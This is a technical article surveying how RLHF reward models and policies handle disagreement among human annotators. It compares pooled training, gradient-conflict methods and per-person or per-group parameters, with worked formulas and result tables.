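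Demographics are an even weaker guide. Xu and Jurgens report that political and racial attitudes correlate with judgments of toxic language, and that moral values affect judgments of offensiveness more than geography or culture does. Demographic traits don't consistently explain differences on less socially charged tasks, such as judging sentiment or whether words have similar meanings. Even where groups differ on average, membership may predict little about an individual. If 60% of one group and 40% of another equally large group prefer short answers, two random members of the same group disagree 48% of the time, compared with 50% for two random people from the combined population. In this case, giving each group its own parameters would leave nearly all the disagreement inside the groups.

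Ghafouri and colleagues also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in how consistent people were, so developers can't easily screen out unreliable annotators in advance.

### Four kinds of disagreement

Disagreement can come from error, ambiguity, taste or a conflict of values, and each calls for a different response.

Averaging reduces errors if people make them independently. If each annotator picks the better response 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of five 94%. Averaging does not remove errors that lean in the same direction. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average than the other half did, and removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between inconsistency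 and lower ratings may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

When annotators disagree because a prompt is ambiguous, they need more information about what the user wants. In one HelpSteer2 example, the user asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response describes the server in the first person, while the other displays a command prompt. Two annotators may choose differently because they imagine different users, and might agree if they knew what this user wanted. The model can ask the user, or the developer can supply the missing context. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues split the judgment into two steps, first choosing a context and then deciding which response is better in it.

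The instructions to annotators can also be ambiguous. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. Both could answer consistently, so repeating the questions wouldn't reveal the problem. Giving each annotator personal parameters would then preserve a misunderstanding that clearer instructions could remove.

The multi-task analogy fits differences in taste best. A developer can treat each person as a task, or each group if its members share a taste, and someone who prefers long answers loses nothing when someone else gets short ones. But disputes over style can also come from different guesses about the user. Annotators who disagree about how technical an explanation of Schrödinger's cat should be may disagree only about how much physics the user knows.

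When values conflict, people also care about the answers the model gives others. One MultiPref prompt is a request for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response lists some, and the other calls physical discipline unacceptable. Separate heads could learn both views, but someone who thinks the advice is wrong may object to anyone receiving it. The developer therefore has to decide whose view prevails, as well as how to model the disagreement. If a language model is used as a judge, its preferences can decide whose view prevails without anyone noticing. Where annotators disagreed about whether to comply or refuse, the judge that Zhang and colleagues tested favoured the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time.

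### Separating lasting differences from noise

Developers often can't tell from ordinary preference labels which kind of disagreement they have. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that very different populations can produce the same anonymous labels. In each row below, half the labels favour the short answer.

| Population | Two people disagree | One person's two answers differ | "No preference", if offered |
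|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers between the two answers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always pick short, half always long | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody cares, but the form forces a choice | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Asking the same people again identifies the second population, and offering a "no preference" option identifies the third. Let $q$ be the probability that a particular person picks the short answer, and $p$ the average of $q$ over everyone. Two random people disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, while one person's two answers differ with average probability $\mathbb{E}[2q(1-q)]$. Subtracting gives

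$$2p(1-p) - \mathbb{E}[2q(1-q)] = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(q),$$

which measures only the lasting differences between people.

In the repeated ChatGPT comparisons, one person's answers typically changed 32% of the time. Two random people can disagree at most 50% of the time on average, since $2p(1-p)$ never exceeds one half, so at least 64% of the disagreement between people would come from individual inconsistency. For strong initial preferences, the share would be at least 52%. These are rough figures from ten people, and switches to "about the same" inflate them. People who remember their first answer would lower them by appearing more consistent than they are.

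Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data, with 512 ordinary labels per comparison plus up to 64 repeated answers and 64 answers with the extra option. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 have three to five labels per comparison, so a developer would probably have to combine many similar comparisons to get enough labels, such as all those where the responses differ mainly in length.

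Repetition still can't separate taste from a conflict of values, because people may be equally consistent about both.

### What pairwise labels hide

Without knowing who made each choice, a developer can't recover the different types of people from pairwise labels, even with unlimited data. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove this for a model in which each person scores responses by a weighted sum of features and makes Bradley-Terry choices. If half the people have weights $w$ and the other half have $-w$, the share who prefer the first response in any pair is

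$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(w^\top\Delta\phi) + \tfrac12\,\sigma(-w^\top\Delta\phi) = \tfrac12,$$

where $\Delta\phi$ is the difference between the two responses' features. The weights have dropped out, so strong opposing tastes, weak opposing tastes and complete indifference all produce the same labels. Shirali and colleagues prove a related limit: without information about annotators, no method that works by minimizing an average loss over the data can reliably estimate how much people's preferences vary.

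A third option can reveal the difference. Suppose a short, a medium and a long answer have brevity 1, 0 and −1, and half the people give brevity a weight of 2 while the other half give it −2. Every pairwise comparison is an even split. If people instead pick their favourite of the three, the medium answer wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{2}+e^{-2}} \approx 0.12,$$

and the short and long answers each get 44%. Indifferent people would choose each answer a third of the time.

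Chidambaram and colleagues use an existing theorem from economics to show that, in this model, the full distribution of weights can be identified if many people each choose one of three responses. They don't have to rank all three or reveal their identity. The theorem requires the responses' features to vary widely, and people's tastes to be unrelated to which questions and responses they see. The second condition fails if Sara labels only cooking questions and David only medical ones.

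Chidambaram and colleagues also prove that pairwise choices are enough if the developer knows who made them and each person judges enough varied pairs to reveal their choice probabilities. Each person must judge at least as many pairs as the reward model has features, which would mean 4,096 pairs for a model based on LLaMA 7B. Raheja and Pochhi, who credit the paper to different authors, restate its other result as Proposition 4.2 of their survey and go too far in concluding that rankings of three or more responses are necessary.

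They tested whether a third option helps, using simulated people with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each person made one choice, and the algorithm trained a separate policy for each type it inferred. For the two opposite personalities, the best policy's accuracy in predicting preferences rose from 51.5% and 55.0% with pairwise choices to 58.4% for both with choices among three. Accuracy for the third personality fell from 65.1% to 63.4%. Policies trained with the true types known reached 76.0% and 77.3% for the opposite pair, so most of the gap between inferred and known types remained. A choice among three options also carries more information than a choice between two, which may account for some of the improvement.

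## Experiments with one model shared by everyone

When a developer can't tell which disagreements are lasting, the simplest choice is to train one model on everybody's labels. Such a model can in theory learn how many people prefer each response, but it may lose accuracy or become overconfident. Several research groups have tried to prevent this with methods for handling conflicting gradients.

### Mixing five preference datasets

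In *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on five public datasets. Two contain chatbot conversations, one judged for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. The other three contain general assistant answers (OASST1), answers based on web searches (WebGPT) and summaries. Using language models of four sizes, the researchers trained a separate reward model on each dataset and one joint model on equal amounts of all five.

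The table gives averages over the five test sets. The accuracies are recalculated from the results on each dataset, because some of the averages printed in the paper don't match those results.

| Parameters | Accuracy, separate models | Accuracy, joint model | Calibration error, separate models | Calibration error, joint model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 65.5% | 62.6% | 0.036 | 0.054 |
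| 2.8 billion | 65.4% | 64.0% | 0.034 | 0.046 |
| 7 billion | 69.4% | 70.1% | 0.033 | 0.057 |
| 13 billion | 70.9% | 70.9% | 0.028 | 0.056 |

Mixing the datasets lowered accuracy by 1 to 3 points for the two smaller models but did not lower it on average for the larger ones. The largest joint model still did 0.6 to 1.6 points worse than the separate models on four of the five datasets, but a gain of 4.9 points on WebGPT, the smallest, made up for these losses. The four losses fit the definition of negative transfer, although differences this small could be due to chance in single runs with 900 to 2,400 test comparisons per dataset.

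Calibration error measures whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a reward model is 90% confident about 100 comparisons. If it gets 90 of them right, it is well calibrated, and if it gets 70 right, its confidence is off by 0.2. Zeng and colleagues sort predictions into ten equal ranges of confidence and average the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\big|.$$

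Here $n_m$ of the $N$ predictions fall in range $m$, $\text{acc}_m$ is the share of them that are correct, and $\text{conf}_m$ is their average confidence. ECE stands for expected calibration error.

The joint model was worse calibrated than the separate ones at every size. Zeng and colleagues conclude that larger models reduce the harm from mixed preferences. The accuracies fit that conclusion, but the calibration gap was widest at 13 billion parameters.

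Contradictory labels don't have to cause this, because a model that predicts 70% when 70% of people pick the short answer about sleep is perfectly calibrated. A more likely cause is that one model has to use the same scale for every dataset. Suppose that, in both the summaries and the web answers, it scores one response a point above the other, which means it is 73% confident that people will prefer that response. If people pick that response 80% of the time in one dataset and 66% in the other, the model is well calibrated overall but off by 7 points in each.

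### Reweighting the datasets

Zeng and colleagues propose a training method called MORE (multi-objective reward learning). They treat a model's score as a reward shared by all the datasets plus a "drift" specific to each dataset, and they try to keep the drift from growing. Each training step uses 16 comparisons from every dataset. MORE computes the gradient of each dataset's loss with respect to the final linear layer, uses MGDA to pick a weight for each dataset, and applies these weights to the losses when updating the whole network. This adds little computation because the final layer is tiny. However, MGDA's guarantee that a small step helps every task then covers only that layer, so changes to the rest of the network may still hurt performance on one of the datasets.

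On the helpfulness and harmlessness test sets, the 7-billion-parameter joint model had an accuracy of 72.40% with ordinary training and 72.32% with MORE. MORE reduced its calibration error from 0.0284 to 0.0143. The separate models had an error of 0.0153, and even a perfectly calibrated model would have a measured error of roughly 0.01 on test sets of this size. MORE therefore removed most of the miscalibration on these two datasets. Across all five datasets, the error fell less, from 0.057 to 0.046. With 13 billion parameters, it fell only from 0.056 to 0.050, and accuracy dropped by 0.6 points.

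The researchers attribute the miscalibration to "over-rewarding", where ordinary training produces extreme scores. Their data don't fit this explanation well. The separate helpfulness model had more extreme score differences than the joint model (its positive outliers averaged 1.15, against 1.05), but its calibration error was less than half as large.

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether a better calibrated reward model leads to a better policy. For each prompt, the language model Alpaca wrote four responses, and they fine-tuned it on the one the reward model scored highest. GPT-4 preferred the policy based on MORE 45% of the time and the one based on ordinary joint training 32% of the time. They take this as evidence that calibration matters, but picking the best of four responses depends only on their order, so halving every score would change the calibration without changing any pick.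 If the improvement is real, it must come from changes in the order of responses that are not reflected in the accuracy figures.

Each task in this study is a dataset that mixes the labels of different annotators. A request for a summary looks different from a question that needs a web search, so the joint model can learn a different rule for each. The study therefore shows that one large reward model can handle several kinds of prompt with little loss of accuracy, but it can't show what happens when two annotators disagree about the same two answers.

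### Rebalancing gradients in policy training

Other researchers have applied gradient-conflict methods to the policy itself. Their tasks are criteria such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, designed GAPO so that an objective that is almost finished no longer holds back the others, as it does with MGDA. GAPO first divides each objective's gradient $g_i$ by a power of its length and then applies MGDA to the results:

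$$\tilde g_i = \frac{g_i}{\lVert g_i\rVert^{p}}, \qquad d = \sum_i \alpha_i \tilde g_i,$$

where the weights $\alpha_i$ make $d$ as short as possible. Each objective then improves in proportion to $\lVert g_i\rVert^{p}$, so one with a long gradient improves faster. Like MORE, GAPO computes its weights from the last layer only.

With two objectives and $p=1$, the two gradients given to MGDA have equal length, so it always weights them equally. GAPO then has the same direction as Nash-MTL. An equation in the paper's appendix applies the weights to the original losses instead, which in this case would be ordinary training with equal weights.

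Li and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral with one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. The table gives the average scores from the same two reward models on new prompts. Safe RLHF maximizes helpfulness subject to a limit on harm, and Fast RL adjusts the weights of the two rewards during training.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
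| None | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Helpfulness only | 9.5 | −11.8 |
| Harmlessness only | −7.2 | 13.1 |
| Safe RLHF | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| Fast RL | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| MGDA | 7.3 | 5.9 |
| GAPO, $p=1$ | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| GAPO, $p=2$ | 7.7 | 6.8 |

Both versions of GAPO beat MGDA on both criteria. The table doesn't include an ordinary weighted sum of the rewards, but Li and colleagues compared one with P-GAPO, a version of their method that lets the user choose the weights. P-GAPO mostly did better when the weight on helpfulness was 0.4 or 0.6, and the weighted sum did slightly better when it was 0.2 or 0.8.

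P-GAPO's direction is $\sum_i \lambda_i g_i/\lVert g_i\rVert$, where $\lambda_i$ is the user's weight. It ignores the angle between the gradients, so it can still raise one of the losses. In the example with gradients $(4,0)$ for Sara and $(-1,1)$ for David, a weight of 0.8 for Sara and 0.2 for David would make David worse off. Any advantage over a weighted sum must therefore come from balancing the lengths of the gradients.

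RACO, the version of CAGrad that Chen and colleagues designed for direct preference optimization, caps each objective's correction weight $p_i$ at the weight $w_i$ that the user chose. If $g_0$ is the weighted gradient $\sum_i w_i g_i$, the update is

$$\tilde g = \sum_i \min(p_i, w_i)\, g_i, \qquad d = g_0 + c\,\lVert g_0\rVert\,\frac{\tilde g}{\lVert \tilde g\rVert}.$$

One of their tests resembles the dispute between Sara and David. It uses 92,858 pairs of Reddit post summaries. For the quality objective, the winner is the summary that human annotators preferred. For the conciseness objective, the winner is always the shorter summary, which is how Sara would choose. The winners differ between the two objectives in 60% of the pairs.

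Suppose that all score differences start at zero and that different pairs give perpendicular gradients of equal length. The two objectives' gradients then have a cosine of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. If quality has a weight of 0.8 and both gradients have length 1, a plain weighted step lowers the quality loss by 0.76 and the conciseness loss by 0.04 per unit of learning rate. With $c=0.4$, the value Chen and colleagues used for two of their models, RACO's step lowers them by 0.70 and 0.35. But at this first step, a developer could get exactly the same direction from a plain weighted sum by changing the weight on quality to 0.61.

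Chen and colleagues compared RACO with a weighted sum of the losses and with AMoPO, another method that needs no reward model. They trained each method with five weightings, and RACO gave the best trade-offs between quality and conciseness for both Qwen3 and Llama 3.1.

Their measure makes clear where this improvement comes from. For each objective, they average $\sigma(z)$ over held-out pairs, where $z$ is the log-probability of the winner minus that of the loser. When the two objectives pick opposite winners, their values for that pair are $\sigma(z)$ and $\sigma(-z)$, which always add up to 1. If 60% of the held-out pairs are disputed, the two averages therefore add up to

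$$0.6 + 0.8\,m,$$

where $m$ is the average on the undisputed pairs. A method can raise this total only by separating winners from losers more sharply where both objectives already agree. RACO apparently did this better than the other methods, but no method can gain anything for both objectives on the disputed pairs.

It isn't obvious why RACO would produce a better model. Like CAGrad, RACO with exact gradients can converge only to stationary points of the weighted loss that ordinary training minimizes. The advantage must come from reaching a different stationary point, or from where training stops before convergence. In the paper's small example, with weights of 0.05 and 0.95, the weighted loss was lower with RACO than with gradient descent after one step (0.39 versus 0.42) but higher after 100 steps (0.22 versus 0.20). RACO's correction in the first step pointed almost the same way as the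 weighted gradient, so it mainly made the step longer, which a higher learning rate would also do.

They also trained models for helpfulness and harmlessness, and GPT-5.1 compared the responses. When the two objectives had equal weight, RACO won between 47% and 71% of comparisons, depending on the model and the competing method. The percentages are consistent with a test of 83 prompts, each judged twice. With so few prompts, chance alone can easily move a win rate 10 points away from 50%.

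### Leaving out disputed responses

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD2PO*, deal with conflict one response at a time. Their method builds on GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response with others to the same prompt. An earlier variant called GDPO computes a separate advantage for each reward and adds them up. GD2PO drops a response before this step if its advantages have different signs. A softer version drops response $n$ only if too much of the total cancels out:

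$$\frac{\big|\sum_i w_i A_n^i\big|}{\sum_i \big|w_i A_n^i\big|} \le \tau.$$

Here $A_n^i$ is the response's advantage on reward $i$, $w_i$ is that reward's weight and $\tau$ is a threshold. Suppose a response has an advantage of 1.2 on helpfulness and −0.2 on harmlessness. The strict version drops it. With equal weights the ratio is 1.0/1.4, or 0.71, so the softer version keeps it at a threshold of 0.5 and drops it at 0.8. Both versions also reduce the influence of prompts that lose many responses.

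With four responses per prompt, Qwen2.5 7B had an average reward for helpfulness and harmlessness of 5.60 with GDPO and 5.70 with the strict version of GD2PO. With eight responses, the averages were 5.70 and 5.72. Most of GD2PO's advantage disappeared with the additional responses, although these require more computation.

In the other experiments, the researchers trained models to call software tools correctly, with one reward for a correct call and another for longer reasoning. The strict version improved the share of correct calls by 1.3 to 1.7 points over the best competing method on each of three models. The researchers averaged five runs, but the standard deviations were between 1.6 and 5 points, so no single model's result is strong evidence of an improvement. In a further test, accuracy was 61.8% when they trained only on the half of the responses with the least conflict and 60.7%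 when they trained only on the half with the most, compared with 61.6% for GDPO on all responses.

These results seem to contradict the experiment in which replacing disputed pairs with undisputed ones lowered the average reward in all nine settings. The difference may be because GD2PO's policy keeps generating new responses and can find some that do well on both rewards, whereas a fixed dataset gains no new ones.

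### Comparison with tuned weights

On image and translation tasks, many gradient-conflict methods lost their advantage when researchers compared them with well-tuned fixed weights over several runs. None of the four methods here has been shown to outperform fixed weights in such a comparison.

| Method | Fixed weights it competed with | Repeated runs in the main results |
|---|---|---|
| MORE | Equal shares only | No |
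| GAPO | Four weightings, for P-GAPO only | No |
| RACO | Five weightings | No |
| GD2PO | Equal weights only | Five, for tool calling only |

RACO comes closest, because the methods it was compared with also produced a range of trade-offs. But Chen and colleagues searched for a good value of $c$ for each model and otherwise mostly used default training settings. A weighted sum might have done better if they had tuned its learning rate.

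### Conflicting criteria and conflicting people

Helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict, but a single response can do well on both. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a user asks for pranks to play on a neighbour. The model trained with GD2PO advises against pranks and suggests ways to get to know the neighbour, such as hosting a block party. Training can make responses like this more likely without making the model less helpful or more harmful. When Sara and David disagree about which of two fixed answers is better, training can satisfy only one of them, unless the policy can find a third answer that both like.

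The four methods would also behave very differently if their tasks were people judging the same two answers:

- MORE and GAPO would learn nothing from the comparison, because the two opposing gradients cancel.
- The strict version of GD2PO would drop both answers. If each camp's weight equals its share of the population, the softer version would train on them only if the larger camp's share exceeded 75% at a threshold of 0.5, or 90% at 0.8. It would work like a vote that requires a large majority.
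- P-GAPO would overstate the majority. Li and colleagues say that their methods also work with direct preference optimization. Normally, the majority's gradient shrinks as the model approaches the true split, which is why training stops at 70%. Dividing by the length removes this effect, so with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 the model would keep moving towards certainty.
- RACO can still learn the 70%, provided that the weights match the size of each camp.

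*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four datasets, each with roughly 8,000 to 40,000 comparisons and several judgments per comparison. It trains one kind of reward model on the share of votes for each response and another on the majority's choice. Researchers could use the same data for a direct test by treating each judge, or each group of judges with similar tastes, as a task. They could then check whether a gradient-conflict method predicts the vote shares on new comparisons better than plain pooling does.

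### Does the shared representation suffer?

A reward model can give poor scores even if its encoder still represents everything that matters. Suppose half the annotators always prefer short answers and half always prefer long ones. Training on their pooled preferences pushes the model to give short and long answers the same score. This can happen because the final layer ignores length or because the encoder stops representing it. The scores would be identical, but a developer could later add a head that uses length for one annotator only if the encoder still represents length.

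The form of the gradient suggests that the encoder loses only part of this information. With a share $p$ of people choosing the first response, the gradient with respect to the feature difference $\Delta\phi$ is

$$\big(\sigma(D)-p\big)\,w.$$

The gradient with respect to the features points along the final layer's weights $w$. If length also affects the features in directions perpendicular to $w$, the loss doesn't directly push the encoder to remove that effect. The gradient also becomes zero once the model predicts the correct share. However, all the features depend on the same network parameters, so a change along $w$ can still disturb the features in other directions.

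Dong and colleagues prove that training the features and the scores together isn't guaranteed, in any given round, to reduce either the loss from missing features or the loss from preferences that no single score can match. We therefore can't rely on training alone to find good features, but the result doesn't mean that pooled training usually damages them.

The experiments on MORE, GAPO, RACO and GD2PO measured scores and responses, which can't settle the question, but a small addition to Zeng and colleagues' study would help. Their 7-billion-parameter joint model scored 72.7% on harmlessness, while the separate model scored 74.8%. Researchers could freeze the joint model's encoder and train a new final layer on the harmlessness data alone. If accuracy returned to about 74.8%, the encoder would still contain the necessary information, and the loss would come from sharing a final layer. If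 it stayed near 72.7%, the joint encoder would lack something the separate one had learned.

Testing disagreement between people would require several versions of one reward model, all starting from the same pretrained network and using the same comparisons. In one version, every label would follow Sara's taste. In two others, half the labels would follow Sara's taste and half David's. One of these two would use a single shared score, and the other would have a separate head for each person.

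The researchers would then freeze each encoder and train simple linear classifiers, called probes, on its features. One probe would predict which of two new responses is longer, another would predict which is friendlier, and two more would predict Sara's and David's choices. They should train each probe once with about 50 labels and once with several thousand, because a probe trained on thousands of labels may recover a feature too faint to learn from 50. They would also need to repeat the training with several random seeds and probe the original pretrained network. If 50 labels were enough to predict David's choices from the pretrained features but not from the pooled ones, pooled training would have damaged information that a personal head needs.

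## Experiments that give annotators or groups their own parameters

A model with separate parameters for each person can fit opposite choices between the same two answers, but it needs enough labels from each person to train those parameters. Researchers have tried designs ranging from a few extra weights per person to a whole network per person.

### A head for each annotator

Davani and colleagues tested separate heads for hate speech detection on the Gab Hate Corpus. They fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, in four ways. The first version had a single output and learned the majority label for each post. The second used a separate copy of BERT for each of the 18 annotators. The other two shared one BERT among all annotators. One of these gave each annotator a single output number, and the other gave each annotator a two-class head.

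The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of flagged posts that are hateful with the share of hateful posts that the model flags. Each of the last three versions predicted the majority label by taking a vote among its outputs.

| Model | F1, majority label | F1, each annotator's own labels | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One output, majority labels | 57.3 | not reported | 20.5 minutes |
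| A network per annotator | 53.5 | 60.9 | 158.4 minutes |
| Shared network, one number per annotator | 56.9 | 60.7 | 22.8 minutes |
| Shared network, one head per annotator | 59.5 | 63.2 | 22.3 minutes |

Separate heads did best on both measures and added little training time. Training a whole network for each annotator took about seven times as long and predicted the majority label worst, probably because some annotators had labelled too few posts to train one.

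A two-class head with weights $w_0$ and $w_1$ predicts hate speech with probability $\sigma((w_1-w_0)^\top h)$, where $h$ is the shared representation. A single output number can express exactly the same predictions, so the 2.5-point difference between the last two rows of the table must come from how training went, not from extra capacity. Nobody scored the majority-label model on each annotator's own labels, which is the comparison that matters most here, so we can't tell how much the heads improved predictions for individuals.

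Davani and colleagues also used the spread among the heads' predictions to estimate how much people would disagree about a post. This worked better than using the majority-label model's confidence, but a single model trained directly to predict disagreement did about as well, with a correlation of 0.47. A developer who only wants to find divisive posts therefore doesn't need a head per person.

Separate heads were less useful on GoEmotions, where 29 of the 82 annotators had labelled fewer than 1,000 posts and six had labelled fewer than 100. Each emotion was also rare. Annotators marked fear in only 1.6% of posts on average, so 1,000 labels would contain about 16 positive examples. Some heads had no positive examples. Separate heads beat the majority-label model on two of six emotions with all 82 annotators, and on four with only the 53 who had labelled more than 1,000 posts. Most of these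 differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

### Grouping annotators who agree

One remedy for sparse labels is to let similar annotators share a head. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) measured how often each pair of annotators agreed on the posts they had both labelled, then clustered annotators with similar patterns of agreement. It usually formed three clusters, because each post typically had at least three labels. The majority label within each cluster became that cluster's training label.

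The experiments covered 15 datasets on sentiment, emotion and hate speech, mostly in African languages. Models with a separate head for each cluster of annotators beat models with a separate head for each annotator on 11 of the 15, and the average F1 score rose from 57.2 to 64.1. Training a separate network for each cluster also beat training one for each annotator on 11 datasets.

Three sentiment datasets account for most of the average gain with heads, improving by 19, 29 and 37 points. The average gain on the other 12 was 1.5 points. Training may have failed in some of the comparisons. On Mozambican Portuguese, the majority-label model scored 26.5, which is what a model gets by labeling every post neutral. On Nigerian Pidgin it scored 23.5, and labeling every post negative gives about 23.7. The heads for individuals were not much better on these two datasets, scoring 32.9 and 25.1.

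Belay and colleagues scored every model against the majority label, so they didn't test whether clustering annotators preserves minority views. Their results do suggest that clustering makes training more stable when some annotators have labelled few examples.

### A few weights over shared factors

A person can also have far fewer parameters than a head. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, write each person's reward as a weighted sum of $J$ shared factors:

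$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \lambda_i^j\,\phi^j(x,y).$$

One network computes the factors $\phi^j$ for everybody, and person $i$ has only the $J$ weights $\lambda_i^j$. The weights can be positive or negative.

Learning the factors and the weights together is unstable, because doubling every factor and halving every weight leaves the predictions unchanged. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore arrange the labels in a table with a row for each person and a column for each pair of responses. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, finds the main patterns in this table and provides starting values for the factors and weights. Training then improves the fit to the labels while a penalty keeps the weights small. Without either step, results varied more between runs.

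For a new person the factors stay fixed, so finding the weights is an ordinary logistic regression with $J$ unknowns. The system, called PReF, chooses each question to reduce uncertainty about the weights as much as possible. If the first few pairs all differed in length, the next pair might differ in formality. With questions chosen this way, 15 answers were as useful as more than 40 answers to randomly chosen questions.

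Most of the tests used simulated people. In one dataset, a language model simulated 84 users, each with two traits, such as a preference for short or for formal answers. PReF needed about 25 times less data from each user than a separate reward model to reach the same accuracy. In another test, with 40 answers per user, using more than six factors helped little.

Shenfeld and colleagues also compared PReF with variational preference learning, which uses a network to turn a person's past answers into a vector. Variational preference learning was slightly ahead after five answers (78% against 77%), but it reached only 80% after 10 and was still there after 20, while PReF rose to 83% and then 85%.

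Another way to handle new users is to give the model a written profile. Participants in PRISM wrote instructions describing how they wanted a model to behave. Responses that followed these instructions beat unpersonalized ones 62% of the time, while PReF's responses won 77% of the time after five answers from the user and 80% after ten. But language models playing the participants provided many of the training labels and also judged the responses, so PReF may partly have learned patterns specific to the simulation.

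The team also ran a test with 28 real people. Each answered 15 questions and then compared 15 personalized responses with GPT-4o's usual ones. The personalized responses won 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 77%. The test had no control in which people saw responses personalized for someone else, so some of the gain could come from changes that nearly everyone likes. Personal weights didn't help for the real people in Eldagla and colleagues' study.

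PReF also needs several people to judge the same pairs, because otherwise it is hard to separate a person's taste from the questions they saw. Few preference datasets have this overlap. PRISM lacks it, so Shenfeld and colleagues added about 50 simulated labels per prompt.

### Sharing factors with a small minority

*SharedRep-RLHF* applies the same idea to groups. If $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of $d$ features from a pretrained model, the reward for group $u$ is

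$$r_u(x,y) = \phi(x,y)^\top B\,w_u,$$

where the matrix $B$ has $K$ columns, one per shared factor, and $w_u$ contains the group's $K$ weights. Unlike PReF's weights, these can't be negative, and they must add up to 1, so opposite tastes need two opposite columns.

The method is meant to fix a weakness of MaxMin-RLHF, which fits a separate reward model for each group and then trains the policy to raise the lowest group reward. A group that supplies few comparisons gets a poor reward model, so training steers the policy toward the wrong goal for that group. In a test with film reviews, where the majority wanted positive reviews and the minority wanted short ones, MaxMin-RLHF served the two groups about equally well only once the minority made up roughly 20% of the data.

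The paper compares the two approaches through bounds on the error in a group's reward parameters. Leaving out constants and a small regularization term, these are

$$\text{separate: } \sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{N_u}}, \qquad \text{shared: } \sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $N_u$ is the number of comparisons from group $u$, $N$ is the number from all groups, and each bound holds with probability $1-\delta$. For a group that supplied 100 of 10,000 comparisons, sharing would make the bound ten times smaller.

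The second bound can't hold in general. Suppose there are two groups and $B$ has two columns. The model can then store each group's reward in its own column, so the best joint fit is the same as two separate fits. If the minority supplied a single comparison, its reward would be estimated from that comparison alone, yet the bound would be the same as if all 10,000 were available to estimate it. The proof mistakenly treats the errors for different groups as a single vector. A correct bound needs another term for the error in learning a group's own weights from its own data.

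The experiments used simulated groups. For film reviews, the majority wanted short text, while the minority put 70% of the weight on positive sentiment and 30% on brevity. For school mathematics, both groups put 20% of the weight on correct answers, but the majority put the rest on brevity and the minority put it on detailed step-by-step reasoning. The table gives the minority's average score. Policies trained on the true rewards reached 0.81 on the reviews and 0.42 on mathematics.

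| Minority share | Reviews, separate | Reviews, shared | Mathematics, separate | Mathematics, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

On the reviews, sharing helped the minority at every minority size tested. On mathematics, it helped minorities of up to 10%, but separate models did better from 15%. The largest gain in win rate was on mathematics with a 5% minority, where the shared model's responses beat those of the policy trained on the true rewards 25% of the time, compared with 5% for separate models.

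The results for mathematics don't closely follow the amount of data. Separate models did better with a 1% minority than with a 5% minority, and the shared model got slightly worse as the minority's share grew. Random variation between training runs probably explains part of this.

It's also unclear why sharing helped. The experiments had two groups each and used 2 columns for the reviews and 16 for mathematics. When the features are fixed and there are at least as many columns as groups, the shared layer doesn't restrict the model. Perhaps training stopped before reaching the best fit. By then, the majority's data would have moved the shared layer towards useful features such as brevity, which the minority's head could use.

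Sharing sometimes helped the minority but hurt the majority. In a test on chatbot conversations with a 1% minority, it raised the minority's average score from −0.04 to 0.02 and lowered the majority's from −0.12 to −0.33.

### Adapters with a shared part

Weights and heads only change how a model uses its final features. If a person's taste depends on something those features don't capture, the network itself has to change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) does this with far fewer added parameters than Recon, which copies whole layers. It freezes a weight matrix with $d_1$ rows and $d_2$ columns and adds a correction $BW$, where $B$ has only $k$ columns and $W$ only $k$ rows.

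*A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses one matrix $B$ for everyone and a separate matrix $W_i$ for each person. $W_i$ determines what information the correction uses from the layer's input, and $B$ determines the directions in which the correction can change the output.

Their error bound includes the term that *SharedRep-RLHF* leaves out. For $U$ people with $n$ comparisons each, the squared gap between the learned policy and the best one is roughly proportional to

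$$\frac{k d_1}{Un} + \frac{k d_2}{n} + \text{bias},$$

without constants, logarithms and a factor for how similar people's tastes are. The first term is the cost of learning $B$ from everybody's data, and it shrinks as more people join. The second is the cost of learning $W_i$, which only person $i$'s own comparisons can reduce. The bias remains if people need corrections that the shared $B$ can't express.

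We can use the same theory to compare designs. The number of comparisons needed per person grows in proportion to the figures below, which are for one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with $k=32$.

| Design | Formula | 5 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full matrix per person | $d_1d_2$ | 16.8 million | 16.8 million |
| Separate adapters | $k(d_1+d_2)$ | 262,000 | 262,000 |
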